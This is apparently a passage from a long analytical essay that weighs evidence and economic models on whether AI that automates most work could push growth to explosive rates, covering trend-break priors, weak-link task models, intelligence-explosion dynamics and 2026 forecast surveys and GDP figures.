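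As the date when growth stopped accelerating, 1880 fits the frontier better than the world. World population growth kept rising, from about 0.8 percent a year in the early 1900s to 2 percent in the 1960s, and Slate Star Codex's *1960* puts the end of the acceleration then. Because ideas cross borders, the larger population elsewhere should have helped growth at the frontier somewhat, though many poor countries had few researchers.

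The steadiness afterwards is harder to explain. Roodman notes that American population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while growth in income per person changed little. A rising share of people working in research could have offset slower population growth, but only through the kind of coincidence that Charles Jones's accounting also requires. Research might also have become harder quickly enough to stop the acceleration without any fall in births. Davidson considers this less likely, because in the models he examined, growth would have kept accelerating if population had continued to respond to output.

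Both men also argue that steady growth needs more explaining than acceleration does. Suppose the level of technology, $A$, grows at a rate proportional to $A^{c}$. Growth speeds up if $c$ is above zero, slows down if it is below, and stays constant only if $c$ is exactly zero. Most theories in which the economy generates its own growth depend on a similarly exact condition. Economists can avoid it by assuming steady population growth, but population is no longer growing steadily. The theoretical case for another century of 2 percent growth is therefore weaker than the line on the chart suggests.

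### A prior from 150 years without a break

A forecaster who trusts none of these theories can still use the steady record to estimate how likely a trend break is. Suppose every year has the same unknown chance $q$ of a break, and that before looking at the record the forecaster considers all values of $q$ from 0 to 1 equally likely. After $n$ years without a break, the probability of at least one in the next $m$ years is

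$$1 - \frac{\int_0^1 (1-q)^{n+m}\,dq}{\int_0^1 (1-q)^{n}\,dq} = \frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

With $n = 150$ years of steady growth, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 25/176, or about 14 percent, for a break in the trend within the next 25 years and 75/226, or about 33 percent, for one within the next 75. The record is therefore good evidence against a break next year but much weaker evidence against one by 2100.

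The starting assumption favors breaks, since it gives a 50 percent chance of one in the first year. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative, gives more weight to values of $q$ near 0 and 1 and lowers the estimates to about 7 and 18 percent.

The definition of a break and the starting date of the record matter even more. The table applies Laplace's rule to several choices, using the corresponding formula where the record contains one or two breaks.

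| Break and period | Breaks so far | Next 25 years | Next 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large lasting change in frontier growth, 150 years | 0 | 14% | 33% |
| The same, since 1820 | 0 | 11% | 27% |
| The same, since 1960 | 0 | 27% | 53% |
| Change of about half a point, 150 years, counting 1930 | 1 | 26% | 55% |
| The same, counting 1930 and 1973 | 2 | 37% | 70% |
| Change as large as farming or industry, since 10,000 BC | 2 | 0.6% | 1.9% |
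| World growth above 30 percent, since 10,000 BC | 0 | 0.2% | 0.6% |

Starting in 1870 or 1960 also involves hindsight, because people chose those dates as the beginning of a steady period. A record that starts just after one break in growth and stops before the next contains no breaks. Starting in 10,000 BC avoids this problem but treats a Stone Age year as equivalent to a year today, even though the economy now changes more in a decade than it once did in a millennium.

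Christiano suggests measuring time in doublings of output instead. By Hanson's count, world output has doubled about 26 times since the first humans, with two jumps to a faster mode. Laplace's rule then gives an 11 percent chance of another jump during the next doubling (about 23 years at 3 percent growth) and a 28 percent chance during the next three (about 70 years). These figures are close to the original 14 and 33 percent, while counting the same two jumps by calendar years gives less than 2 percent for the next 75 years. Measuring time in doublings rather than years therefore raises the estimate more than tenfold, and two jumps are too few to show which unit is right.

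The higher figures are probabilities of any break, not of explosive growth specifically. A break can be a slowdown, and most accelerations could be far too small to reach 30 percent growth. If half of all breaks were accelerations and one acceleration in ten were that large, the 33 percent chance of a break by about 2100 would imply less than a 2 percent chance of explosive growth. The one-in-ten figure is only an illustration. Both earlier jumps raised growth more than a hundredfold by Hanson's estimates, while the American changes around 1930 and 1973 were tiny by comparison.

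### Whether AI is an exception to the record

The main objection to this whole calculation is that no year in the record had machines able to do nearly all human work. The chance of explosive growth, $E$, depends on whether such machines, $M$, exist:

$$P(E) = P(M)\,P(E \mid M) + P(\text{not } M)\,P(E \mid \text{not } M)$$

The last 150 years are strong evidence that $P(E \mid \text{not } M)$ is very small, but only indirect evidence about $P(E \mid M)$, because $M$ was false in every one of those years. Electricity and computers took over many tasks without a lasting acceleration in growth, which counts against large effects from partial automation. But if growth is slow because people still have to do the remaining tasks, automating nearly all work could raise growth a lot even if automating half of it would not.

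The objection is therefore sound, and it makes the 150 years without such machines evidence about how often they appear. Someone who knew nothing else could apply Laplace's rule to their arrival and get the same 14 and 33 percent. But forecasters can also observe what AI can already do and how fast it is improving. Davidson consulted estimates of the probability that AI able to replace human labour, or something close to it, would exist by 2080, and they ranged from about 15 to 70 percent. All of them predate the recent advances, so a forecaster today should replace them with current evidence.

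Separating the two probabilities also exposes hidden assumptions. Someone who thinks machines of this kind have a 50 percent chance of being built this century, but explosive growth has only a 1 percent chance, must believe that the machines, if built, would have at most a 2 percent chance of causing it. That may be right, for instance if a few tasks that machines can't do hold back the rest, but the record of steady growth alone isn't enough to show it.

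Sceptics answer that earlier enthusiasts also claimed an exception. Edison's power station in 1882 and cheap microchips in the 1970s were also unprecedented, yet income per person stayed near its trend line. In the late 1990s some people took the American productivity revival for a new industrial revolution, but it lasted ten years. Hanson cites forecasts from 1998 and 1999 that computers might replace most human labour once a desktop machine matched the raw computing power of the brain, around the mid-2020s. World growth has shown no such change so far.

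Davidson responds that the long record also contains real exceptions. Someone in 1400 or 1900 who dismissed any growth rate outside the range already observed would have been wrong. He also says his argument is partly that this time will be the same, because AI would bring back the feedback that operated before 1880. That describes his theory fairly, but the theory depends on the feedback having caused the earlier acceleration, and the ancient data are too poor to confirm that.

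The failed predictions are a good reason to distrust confident dates for when machines will be able to do nearly all work. They are weaker evidence about what would happen after such machines arrived, because none of the earlier technologies came close to replacing labour across the economy. AI's novelty alone doesn't justify expecting an exception to steady growth, since every major invention was once new. The case for an exception depends on whether AI can remove the need for human workers, which electricity and earlier computers did not do.

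## Growth models in which AI automates most work

Machines have been taking over human tasks for at least 150 years, and American income per person has still grown at about 2 percent a year. A model in which AI causes explosive growth therefore has to explain why earlier automation did not. Several economists have built models that can do this by treating production as a long list of tasks, each done by either people or machines. They mostly agree that growth could explode if machines did everything, but they disagree about how long the last human tasks would hold growth back.

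### Full automation and the last few tasks

Most of this work builds on a 2019 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) summarises the model's two main results. Growth can explode if AI fully automates both the production of goods and the search for new ideas, but a few tasks that AI can't do may be enough to prevent this.

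The first result brings back the AK equation, in which growth equals $iA - \delta$. The equation described the post-war economy badly because extra machines were of little use without extra workers. In a fully automated economy, machines don't need workers, so doubling the machines doubles output. The economy in the earlier example invests 21 percent of its output and grows by 2 percent a year. Its growth rises to 9 percent if better technology doubles what each machine produces, and to 30 percent if machines become five times as productive. Machines also do the research in this economy, and their number grows every year, so their productivity keeps improving. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, show that once automation has gone far enough, output in such a model becomes infinite in finite time.

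Trammell and Korinek reviewed several strands of this literature and concluded that fully automating production would by itself dramatically raise growth, while automating research might not.

The same kind of model can also produce steady growth. The share of income that goes to the owners of capital rises when machines take over more tasks and falls when machines improve at tasks they already do, because those tasks become cheap. Benjamin Jones and X. Liu showed in 2024 that the two effects can balance, which gives steady growth and stable income shares while automation is still far from complete. A long record of 2 percent growth is therefore compatible with a theory that predicts much faster growth later.

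### The weak-links formula

The idea of weak links, tasks that production cannot do without, goes back to a 1993 model by Michael Kremer. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger even though the rest of the shuttle worked.

To see how much weak links matter, divide all tasks into those that AI makes free, $X_F$, and the others, $X_O$. Output is

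$$Y^{\rho} = a_F X_F^{\rho} + a_O X_O^{\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

where $a_F$ and $a_O$ reflect how important the tasks are. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At 0, production needs tasks in fixed proportions. At any value below 1, $\rho$ is negative and no task is dispensable.

In a competitive economy, the tasks that AI will make free initially account for a share $s = a_F (X_F/Y)^{\rho}$ of total costs, so the others account for $1-s = a_O (X_O/Y)^{\rho}$. If $X_F$ becomes unlimited, $X_F^{\rho}$ falls to zero because $\rho$ is negative. The new level of output, $Y'$, then satisfies $Y'^{\rho} = a_O X_O^{\rho} = (1-s)\,Y^{\rho}$, which gives

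$$\frac{Y'}{Y} = (1-s)^{-\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

If tasks that make up half of all costs become free, output rises by 19 percent when $\sigma$ is 0.2 and doubles when $\sigma$ is 0.5. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports that Jones, in a 2026 essay, also calculates a 19 percent rise in GDP if AI replaces all cognitive labour and so takes over half of the economy's inputs. Jones and Tonetti get almost the same gain by assuming instead that cognitive labour is a third of GDP and $\sigma$ is 0.3.

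Jones's favourite example is software, which makes up about 2 percent of the American economy. In slides from May 2026, Jones concludes that infinite software would make Americans only 2 percent richer. The formula gives this result when $\sigma$ is 0.5. When $\sigma$ is 0.2, the value that produces the 19 percent figure, infinite software would make them only 0.5 percent richer.

However, the formula holds the output of all the other tasks constant, as if people whose work AI takes over did nothing useful afterwards. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the output of those tasks would rise by a factor of $1/(1-s)$, and the total gain would be $(1-s)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$. The table compares the two assumptions.

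| Share of costs that becomes free | Output multiple, σ = 0.2 | Output multiple, σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.2, displaced workers move to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| 33% | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 10 | 18 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 100 | 316 |

An accountant can't become an electrician in a month, so the lower figures are more realistic for the first few years. Over thirty years, most people entering the workforce could train for whatever work was left, so the last column is the better guide. If AI replaced half of all inputs over that period, it would add about 0.6 percentage points a year to growth using the lower figure and 2.9 points using the higher one. Jones and Tonetti let workers move to other work in their historical estimates and simulations, but not in the simple examples people quote.

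Explosive growth is hard to reach under either assumption. Ten years of 30 percent growth multiplies output by almost 14. To achieve this with $\sigma$ at 0.2, AI would have to make 88 percent of tasks free within the decade if displaced workers moved to other tasks immediately, and more than 99.99 percent if they didn't move at all.

### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti estimate how much automation contributed to American growth after 1950. In their model, a firm gives a task to machines when machines become cheaper than people. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people do:

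$$\text{TFP growth} = z + h + s_K\,(m - h)$$

Here $m$ is the yearly improvement of machines at their tasks, $h$ is the yearly improvement of people at theirs, $z$ covers all other sources, and $s_K$ is capital's share of income.

No agency records which tasks machines have taken over, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it. They had the tool list a hundred or more essential tasks in each industry that people could in principle perform, and estimate how far businesses had automated each one at various dates. The estimated automated share for private business as a whole was 33 percent in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. This means machines took over an average of about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

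The results depend heavily on this number. When automation concentrates workers on fewer tasks, each task has more people, which raises the productivity of labour by $x/(1-\sigma)$ a year, where $x$ is the automation rate. With $\sigma$ at 0.3, the increase is 2.4 points. Labour's contribution to productivity, as Jones and Tonetti measure it, grew by only 2.3 percent a year, so $z$ and $h$ account for none of that growth. All of the 1.2 percent yearly growth in TFP must have come from machines, which improved at least 3.6 points a year faster than people.

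They then calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but taken over no new tasks. The tasks that machines already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell from a third to almost zero, instead of rising to 42 percent. Further improvements in those machines would have added almost nothing to output, and business TFP growth would have been 87 percent lower.

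The 87 percent figure is much less certain than it looks. It falls to 57 percent if $\sigma$ is 0.1 and rises to an implausible 134 percent if $\sigma$ is 0.5. If ChatGPT overstated the automation rate by a factor of two, the minimum advantage of machines over people drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti report no figure for the lost growth in that case. They describe the March 2026 draft as preliminary. Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk they gave a month earlier, puts automation's share of past growth at around half.

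The calculation also assumes that machines would have improved just as fast if nobody could use them for anything new. Jones and Tonetti concede that inventors would probably have worked on other things. The 87 percent therefore describes where productivity growth came from, and the loss from a freeze in 1950 could have been much smaller.

If they are even roughly right, the 2 percent trend already includes the effects of rapid automation, and AI can raise growth only by speeding automation up. In their model, when capital's share of income is stable, output per worker grows at about $z + h + x/(1-\sigma)$, where $x$ is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With $z+h$ near zero and $\sigma$ at 0.3, growth of 30 percent a year requires $x$ to be 21 percent, about twelve times the rate since 1950. At that pace, machines would take over half of the remaining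 tasks every three years or so.

### Two simulations of the future

In Jones and Tonetti's model of future growth, automation speeds itself up. A fixed share of output pays for research, and new ideas improve machines much more than people. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. Each advance takes more research than the last, as in the work of Bloom and colleagues.

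In the slower of Jones and Tonetti's two simulations, machines keep the average advantage they have had since 1950, and growth rises to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income in 2060 is 13 percent above the old trend. For these figures to fit together, growth must reach 2.5 percent before 2075, because if it took until then, the gain by 2060 would be nearer 7 percent. An older draft of the paper gave a gain of 19 percent for 2060.

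The other simulation assumes that machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, where they have improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In Jones's slides from May, growth in the fast case reaches 13 percent instead.

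The fast simulation already overstates growth, since it starts at 4.2 percent, about twice the rate the United States has recorded in the 2020s. If the economy began to behave like the computer industry only in 2030, it would reach each stage at least a decade later than in the simulation. Assuming that the whole economy will behave this way is also very demanding, because nursing and construction would have to change as fast as electronics manufacturing did.

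Jones and Tonetti ran three versions of each simulation, because no one can tell from the past whether people will always have to do some tasks. In one, machines eventually do everything. In another, 3 percent of tasks are never automated, and growth ends up at about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people themselves improve. In the middle version, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. In the slow simulation, growth is practically the same in all three versions for 75 years, so a forecaster couldn't use growth figures to tell which of these futures was coming until late in the century.

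The very long run in the middle version depends on a number, $\Phi$, that measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. If it is below 1, growth settles at

$$g = \frac{\Phi\,n}{1-\Phi}$$

where $n$ is population growth. If it is above 1, growth explodes. Jones and Tonetti calculate $\Phi$ as 0.95 for private business and 2.06 for computers. With population growing by 1 percent a year, a value of 0.95 means eventual growth of 19 percent a year, although the economy takes centuries to get close.

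Because 0.95 is so close to 1, the outcome depends on small changes in the inputs. The approximate formula for $\Phi$ gives 0.88 when $\sigma$ is 0.2, which lowers eventual growth to 7 percent. When $\sigma$ is 0.4, it gives 1.1 and growth explodes. If population stops growing, as falling birth rates suggest it will, eventual growth is zero in the cases where $\Phi$ is below 1. The slow path to 2075 is fairly robust to these changes, but the model provides almost no guidance about the following century.

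### Estimates for the next ten years and for the century

The best-known low estimate is Daron Acemoglu's from 2024. He multiplied the share of work that AI is likely to affect by the cost savings in that work, the same sector-share arithmetic that explained the small effect of computers. As Jones and Tonetti report, he found that AI would raise TFP growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and got 0.7 points. After ten years, AI would have made the economy at most 1 percent more productive by Acemoglu's estimate and about 7 percent by theirs.

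Both estimates cover only the tools and uses that economists could foresee in 2024, so they are not evidence about AI that does most work. They are also consistent with the slow simulation, in which income in 2040 is only 3 percent above trend, because the same theory can imply a barely visible effect at first and an enormous one later.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, considered AI that can broadly replace human labour and put the odds of explosive growth this century at roughly even. They reviewed arguments on both sides, including regulation and physical bottlenecks. Their reasoning and odds resemble those of Davidson, who put the chance at better than one in three given such AI. Both estimates are judgements about how far the models apply, since no model produces such odds by itself.

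### Automated AI research

A separate group of models concentrates on AI that improves AI, which could speed up automation far beyond its historical rate. They start from the semi-endogenous equation, in which knowledge $A$ grows at the rate $R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$ and $R$ is the number of researchers. If AI does the research, and $A$ now measures how efficiently AI uses computing power, then a fixed amount of computing power $C$ supplies $R = CA$ researchers. Substituting this gives

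$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = C^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Progress slows if $\beta$ is larger than $\lambda$ and accelerates if $\beta$ is smaller. Each improvement in efficiency also enlarges the research staff, which can more than make up for ideas becoming harder to find.

Forecasters usually use past data to estimate which effect is stronger. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the conventional reasoning that if the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research effort behind it, the feedback should be strong enough for an explosion once AI does the research. But a million copies of an AI working at once can't do everything one copy could do in a million times as long, because some steps have to wait for the results of others. This lowers $\lambda$ and could delay an explosion.

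Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that the simple equation treats a large enough group of first-year computer science students as equal to the best AI researcher in the world. He replaces it with a task model in which AI can progress in two ways, by performing more research tasks or by performing its current tasks with less computing power. Progress of only one kind eventually stalls. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks that still need humans hold research back, and if it only becomes more capable, the available computing power has to cover more and more tasks.

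Tadepalli estimates how many times capability and efficiency each double when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress is self-reinforcing only if both numbers are above 1. His estimates are 3.45 for capability (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). In 49 percent of his simulations, AI progress keeps accelerating without more computing power or human researchers. The outcome is therefore very uncertain, and he attributes almost half of the uncertainty to poor data on efficiency. The model also omits the computing power needed to train new systems and run experiments, and including it could lower the odds.

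Faster AI research may raise GDP only slightly if people still make most goods and services. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) therefore also models the rest of the economy, where discoveries in one field help research in others and higher output funds more research everywhere. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, with full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years.

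The gap between six years and the several decades in Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation comes largely from the choice of data. Davidson and colleagues extrapolate from the recent pace of AI progress, while Jones and Tonetti extrapolate from the much slower spread of automation through whole industries. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't prevent the explosion if task automation advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti would agree, but automation has never advanced that fast in their data.

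The six-year figure is also somewhat suspect for a mathematical reason. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that models of this type make progress proportional to a power of $A$, and in that form anything faster than exponential growth becomes infinite at a definite date. If progress instead follows the equally simple $\dot A = A\log A$, $A$ eventually exceeds every exponential but stays finite at every date. For growth to become infinite, the time one AI needs to produce a better one has to shrink towards zero, and training runs and experiments take time. Ord's point makes precise dates less credible and rules out literal infinity, which nobody expects, but it doesn't rule out 30 percent growth.

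### Whether the weak links will last

Jones and Tonetti have evidence for a low $\sigma$, although critics say that economists merely assume weak links. A review of many studies puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at about 0.3, and more recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. The model's $\sigma$ must be lower than these figures, because firms can also respond to cheaper machines by giving them new tasks. The share of business income paid to owners of computing equipment also suggests a low $\sigma$. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since dropped to 3.0 percent, even though computing power has multiplied. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have kept growing.

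So there is evidence for weak links in the past economy. But nobody has measured how many tasks will still need people once AI and robots are good at nearly everything. The slow simulation is a structural model, but its most important input is the future of automation, which it extrapolates from the trend in data from 1950 to 2023.

The blogger Bayesian Investor disputes this input. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that will probably need people for several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia through the night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks are needed for growth, and expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. On this view, $\sigma$ stops mattering once people no longer do the weak-link tasks. The argument depends on general-purpose robots arriving around the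 end of this decade, a date Bayesian Investor supports mostly by extrapolating from progress on cognitive tasks.

It also dismisses $\sigma$ too quickly. Land, energy and minerals can be weak links too. Suppose inputs that account for 5 percent of costs cannot expand at all, while AI makes everything else free. By the formula, output can then at most double if $\sigma$ is 0.2, or rise 20-fold if $\sigma$ is 0.5. Growth of 30 percent a year for a decade would require a 14-fold rise. Few inputs are completely fixed for ten years, and better technology can economise on them, but automating all labour may not be enough on its own for such growth.

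Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that nothing in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI. In the model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks according to a fixed pattern, whereas real firms would direct their research at the bottlenecks, where the profits would be. The model also has no separate stock of AI ideas, so AI can't improve itself faster than the rest of technology improves. Adding either targeted research or a separate stock of AI ideas would probably make faster growth arrive sooner. Coey admits that "it takes a model to beat a model" and doesn't offer one.

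Jones and Tonetti can reply that their theory already allows the critics' conclusion, since growth explodes once machines can do everything and weak links only determine the delay. They can also point out that firms have had good reasons to remove bottlenecks for 70 years, and that the data include whatever those firms achieved. This second reply is strong against Coey's point about directed research but weak against Bayesian Investor's, because no firm had a general substitute for human workers in those years.

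The disagreement is mainly about the automation rate, and future data on that rate can settle it much sooner than growth figures can. At the historical rate of 1.7 percent a year, the share of tasks that people perform in American business would fall from 19 percent in 2023 to about 17 percent in 2030. At the 21 percent a year needed for explosive growth, it would fall below 5 percent.

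## Forecasts and growth figures for the United States in 2026

Most economists who have made detailed forecasts of AI's effects expect American growth to stay close to its old rate. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 27 people working in the AI industry, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. Respondents spent about eight hours on the survey between October 2025 and February 2026. In every group, the median forecast for GDP growth in 2025–29 was about 2.5 percent a year, compared with 2.0 percent in the typical official or private forecast.

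Only about 3 percent of the experts invited took part, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than those who did not. Karger and colleagues reweighted the economists' answers to adjust for these differences, which changed the results little. But reweighting can't correct for a special interest in AI among those willing to spend a day taking part.

### Three scenarios and growth per person

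The survey also asked for forecasts under three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and runs robots that can work in any home or factory. The scenarios describe abilities, so respondents had to judge how quickly businesses would use them. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39 percent, the moderate one 47 percent, and the rapid one 14 percent.

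The table shows the median forecasts of yearly GDP growth. Karger and colleagues combine the industry and policy groups as AI experts.

| Group | All things considered, 2025–29 | All things considered, 2045–49 | Rapid scenario, 2025–29 | Rapid scenario, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
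| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

These are forecasts of total GDP, so comparing them with the 2 percent trend requires subtracting population growth. The American population grew by 0.7 percent a year in the 2010s, and low birth rates and falling immigration should reduce that. The economists' main forecast works out to 2.2 percent a year per person if the population grows by 0.3 percent a year, and 1.8 percent if it grows by 0.7 percent. Given the uncertainty about population growth, their forecast is consistent with the old trend.

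Official forecasters expect the trend to weaken. The paper's abstract gives 1.7 percent as the typical long-run forecast of total growth, although the two forecasts the paper compares for 2045–49 are lower, at 1.3 and 1.6 percent. All of these forecasts imply growth per person below 2 percent. The economists' optimism about AI is thus mostly a belief that AI will prevent a slowdown.

The rapid scenario looks more dramatic when growth is measured per person. Karger and colleagues compare it with the boom of 1951–73, when total GDP grew by 4.06 percent a year, and conclude that the economists' forecast is within historical experience. But the population was growing much faster then, and GDP per person rose by only about 2.5 percent a year. With population growth of 0.3 percent, the economists' 3.5 percent means 3.2 percent per person, well above the rate during the post-war boom. (Karger and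 colleagues do mention this effect of population growth.) If growth moved steadily from the economists' forecast for 2025–29 to their forecast for 2045–49, income per person in 2050 would be about 30 percent above the 2 percent trend line.

That is still far below explosive growth. In the rapid scenario, the economists' median range for 2045–49 is 1 to 7 percent, and the AI experts' is 2.3 to 9.3 percent. Each range is meant to have an 80 percent chance of containing the outcome. Some experts did forecast growth well above 10 percent, but Karger and colleagues capped the pooled distributions at 10 percent, so they can't show how likely 30 percent growth is.

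### History as a reason for caution

The respondents also explained their forecasts in writing. Economists most often argued that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly, and pointed to the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, several doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because none has done so before. The respondents with the highest forecasts expected scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these obstacles.

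Slow adoption is a good reason to expect little extra growth in 2025–29, since most of that period comes before the scenario's AI exists. It is a weaker reason for 2045–49, when businesses would have had at least fifteen years to use machines that outperform people at most tasks. In the rapid scenario, the AI experts' median rises by 1.6 percentage points between the two periods, as one would expect if adoption were slow, but the economists' median rises by only 0.2. Either the economists expect lasting bottlenecks, or they expect adoption to take even longer. The second is possible, because electricity and computing each took about 25 years to produce their surge in productivity.

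For 2045–49, the economists' growth forecast under rapid AI progress is one percentage point above their main forecast. Syverson estimated that past general-purpose technologies added 1 to 1.5 points to productivity growth, so the economists are treating AI that surpasses people at most work as roughly comparable to electricity, although there is no historical example of such AI. The survey's designers also suspect that respondents anchored somewhat on past growth rates, because the forecasting page displayed them prominently.

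### Published forecasts from 0.07 to 30 points

Published forecasts differ far more than the medians in the survey. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists fourteen estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth. Ten are 1.5 percentage points or less, including those from the OECD, the International Monetary Fund and Goldman Sachs. Two are between 2.5 and 3 points. The last two are 18 points, from Korinek and Suh, and 30 points, from Epoch AI's GATE model. These two come from models in which AI eventually does nearly all work, while the lower estimates come from studies of AI as a tool.

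The figures are not strictly comparable, because some refer to TFP and others to output per hour or GDP, and several cover Europe or the whole world. The two highest are total growth rates, so the extra growth is closer to 16 and 27 percentage points.

Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 points, the lowest, assumes that AI could affect 20 percent of tasks and that firms will find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. Firms save 27 percent of labour costs on each automated task, which raises productivity by 0.71 percent over the decade after allowing for labour's share of total costs. If AI took over every task with the same savings, the total gain would be about 15 percent, or 1.4 points a year. The estimate therefore depends as much on the modest saving per task as on the small number of tasks, and with that saving no amount of automation could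 produce explosive growth. The calculation would have to change for machines that did a task for a tenth of the labour cost.

The GATE model describes what a planner would do to make people as well off as possible. That planner would have invested about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, whereas actual American spending on data centres and their equipment has reached about $840 billion a year. Ege Erdil, the model's lead author, said that he did not personally expect American growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years. Growth has been about 2 percent in the first two of those years, so reaching that average would now require growth of 38 percent a year in the other eight.

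AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) makes a similar comparison and traces the range to three disputes that data could settle. The first is whether AI will master tasks such as diagnosis or teaching, which have no clear measure of success. If it can't, wages in those jobs should hold up while copywriters' wages fall. The second is whether regulation, liability and habit will keep firms from using AI that works. If they do, adoption should level off in fields such as health care. The third is whether AI can produce new ideas. If it can, research output should start to rise with computing power instead of the number of researchers.

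In May 2026, AI Frontiers judged that the evidence so far favoured the sceptics on all three. Fewer than 10 percent of firms in most sectors were using AI, wage gaps between occupations had not narrowed, and patents per researcher showed no acceleration. The judgement on research has held up least well. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) cites AI's more recent work on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, as one sign that AI is speeding up research directly. But mathematics is a tiny part of the economy, and faster discovery would take years to show up in patents and longer to show up in GDP.

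### Disagreement about AI or about the economy

Cunningham argues that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, and much less about what a given level of AI would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing the variation in the economists' forecasts into parts. For growth in 2025–29, about 79 percent of the variation comes from each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario, and another 5 percent from uncertainty about which scenario will happen. Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario accounts for 16 percent, and disagreement about the probability of each scenario accounts for only 0.3 percent.

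So the economists in the survey disagree much more about AI's effects than about its progress. They do disagree about progress, with the middle half giving the rapid scenario anything from a 7 to a 20 percent chance. It hardly affects their growth forecasts because they think the scenario would change growth so little. If $p$ is the probability of the rapid scenario, a difference of opinion about it changes the forecast by

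$$\Delta g = \Delta p \times (g_{\text{rapid}} - g_{\text{other}})$$

The economists expect about 3.3 percent growth in the rapid scenario and 2.3 percent otherwise, so a 13-point difference in $p$, the probability of the rapid scenario, changes the growth forecast by 0.13 percentage points. Among people who expected 30 percent growth in the rapid scenario, the same difference would change the forecast by 3.6 points, and disagreement about AI progress could easily be the main reason their forecasts differ. The result is sound for this panel, but it does not refute Cunningham's claim about the wider debate, which includes many people who expect growth that high.

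The method also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts disagreement about which is more likely as disagreement about effects. Correcting this would change little, since the economists' forecasts for the two differ by only 0.6 points. A second panel, which answered in February 2026, supports the main finding. Its members gave the rapid scenario higher probabilities, but their economic forecasts were much the same.

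### Growth and productivity in 2025–26

US GDP per person rose by about 2.0 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, in line with the long-run trend. Quarterly growth in total GDP has varied much more since the start of 2025. The annual rate was 0.1 percent in the first quarter of that year, 4.0 percent in the second and 0.2 percent in the fourth. It reached 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, after 2.2 percent in the second, according to Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*.

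The first estimate of third-quarter growth was 3.4 percent. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) attributed most of the improvement on the previous quarter to inventories (goods produced but not yet sold), whose contributions to growth often reverse. The revision to 4.3 percent came from stronger business investment and consumer spending. The Bureau of Economic Analysis will publish its third estimate on 23 December, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Calls for Probe After U.S. Q3 GDP Growth Revised to 4.3%* (2026). *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) reports a running estimate of 2.9 percent for the fourth quarter.

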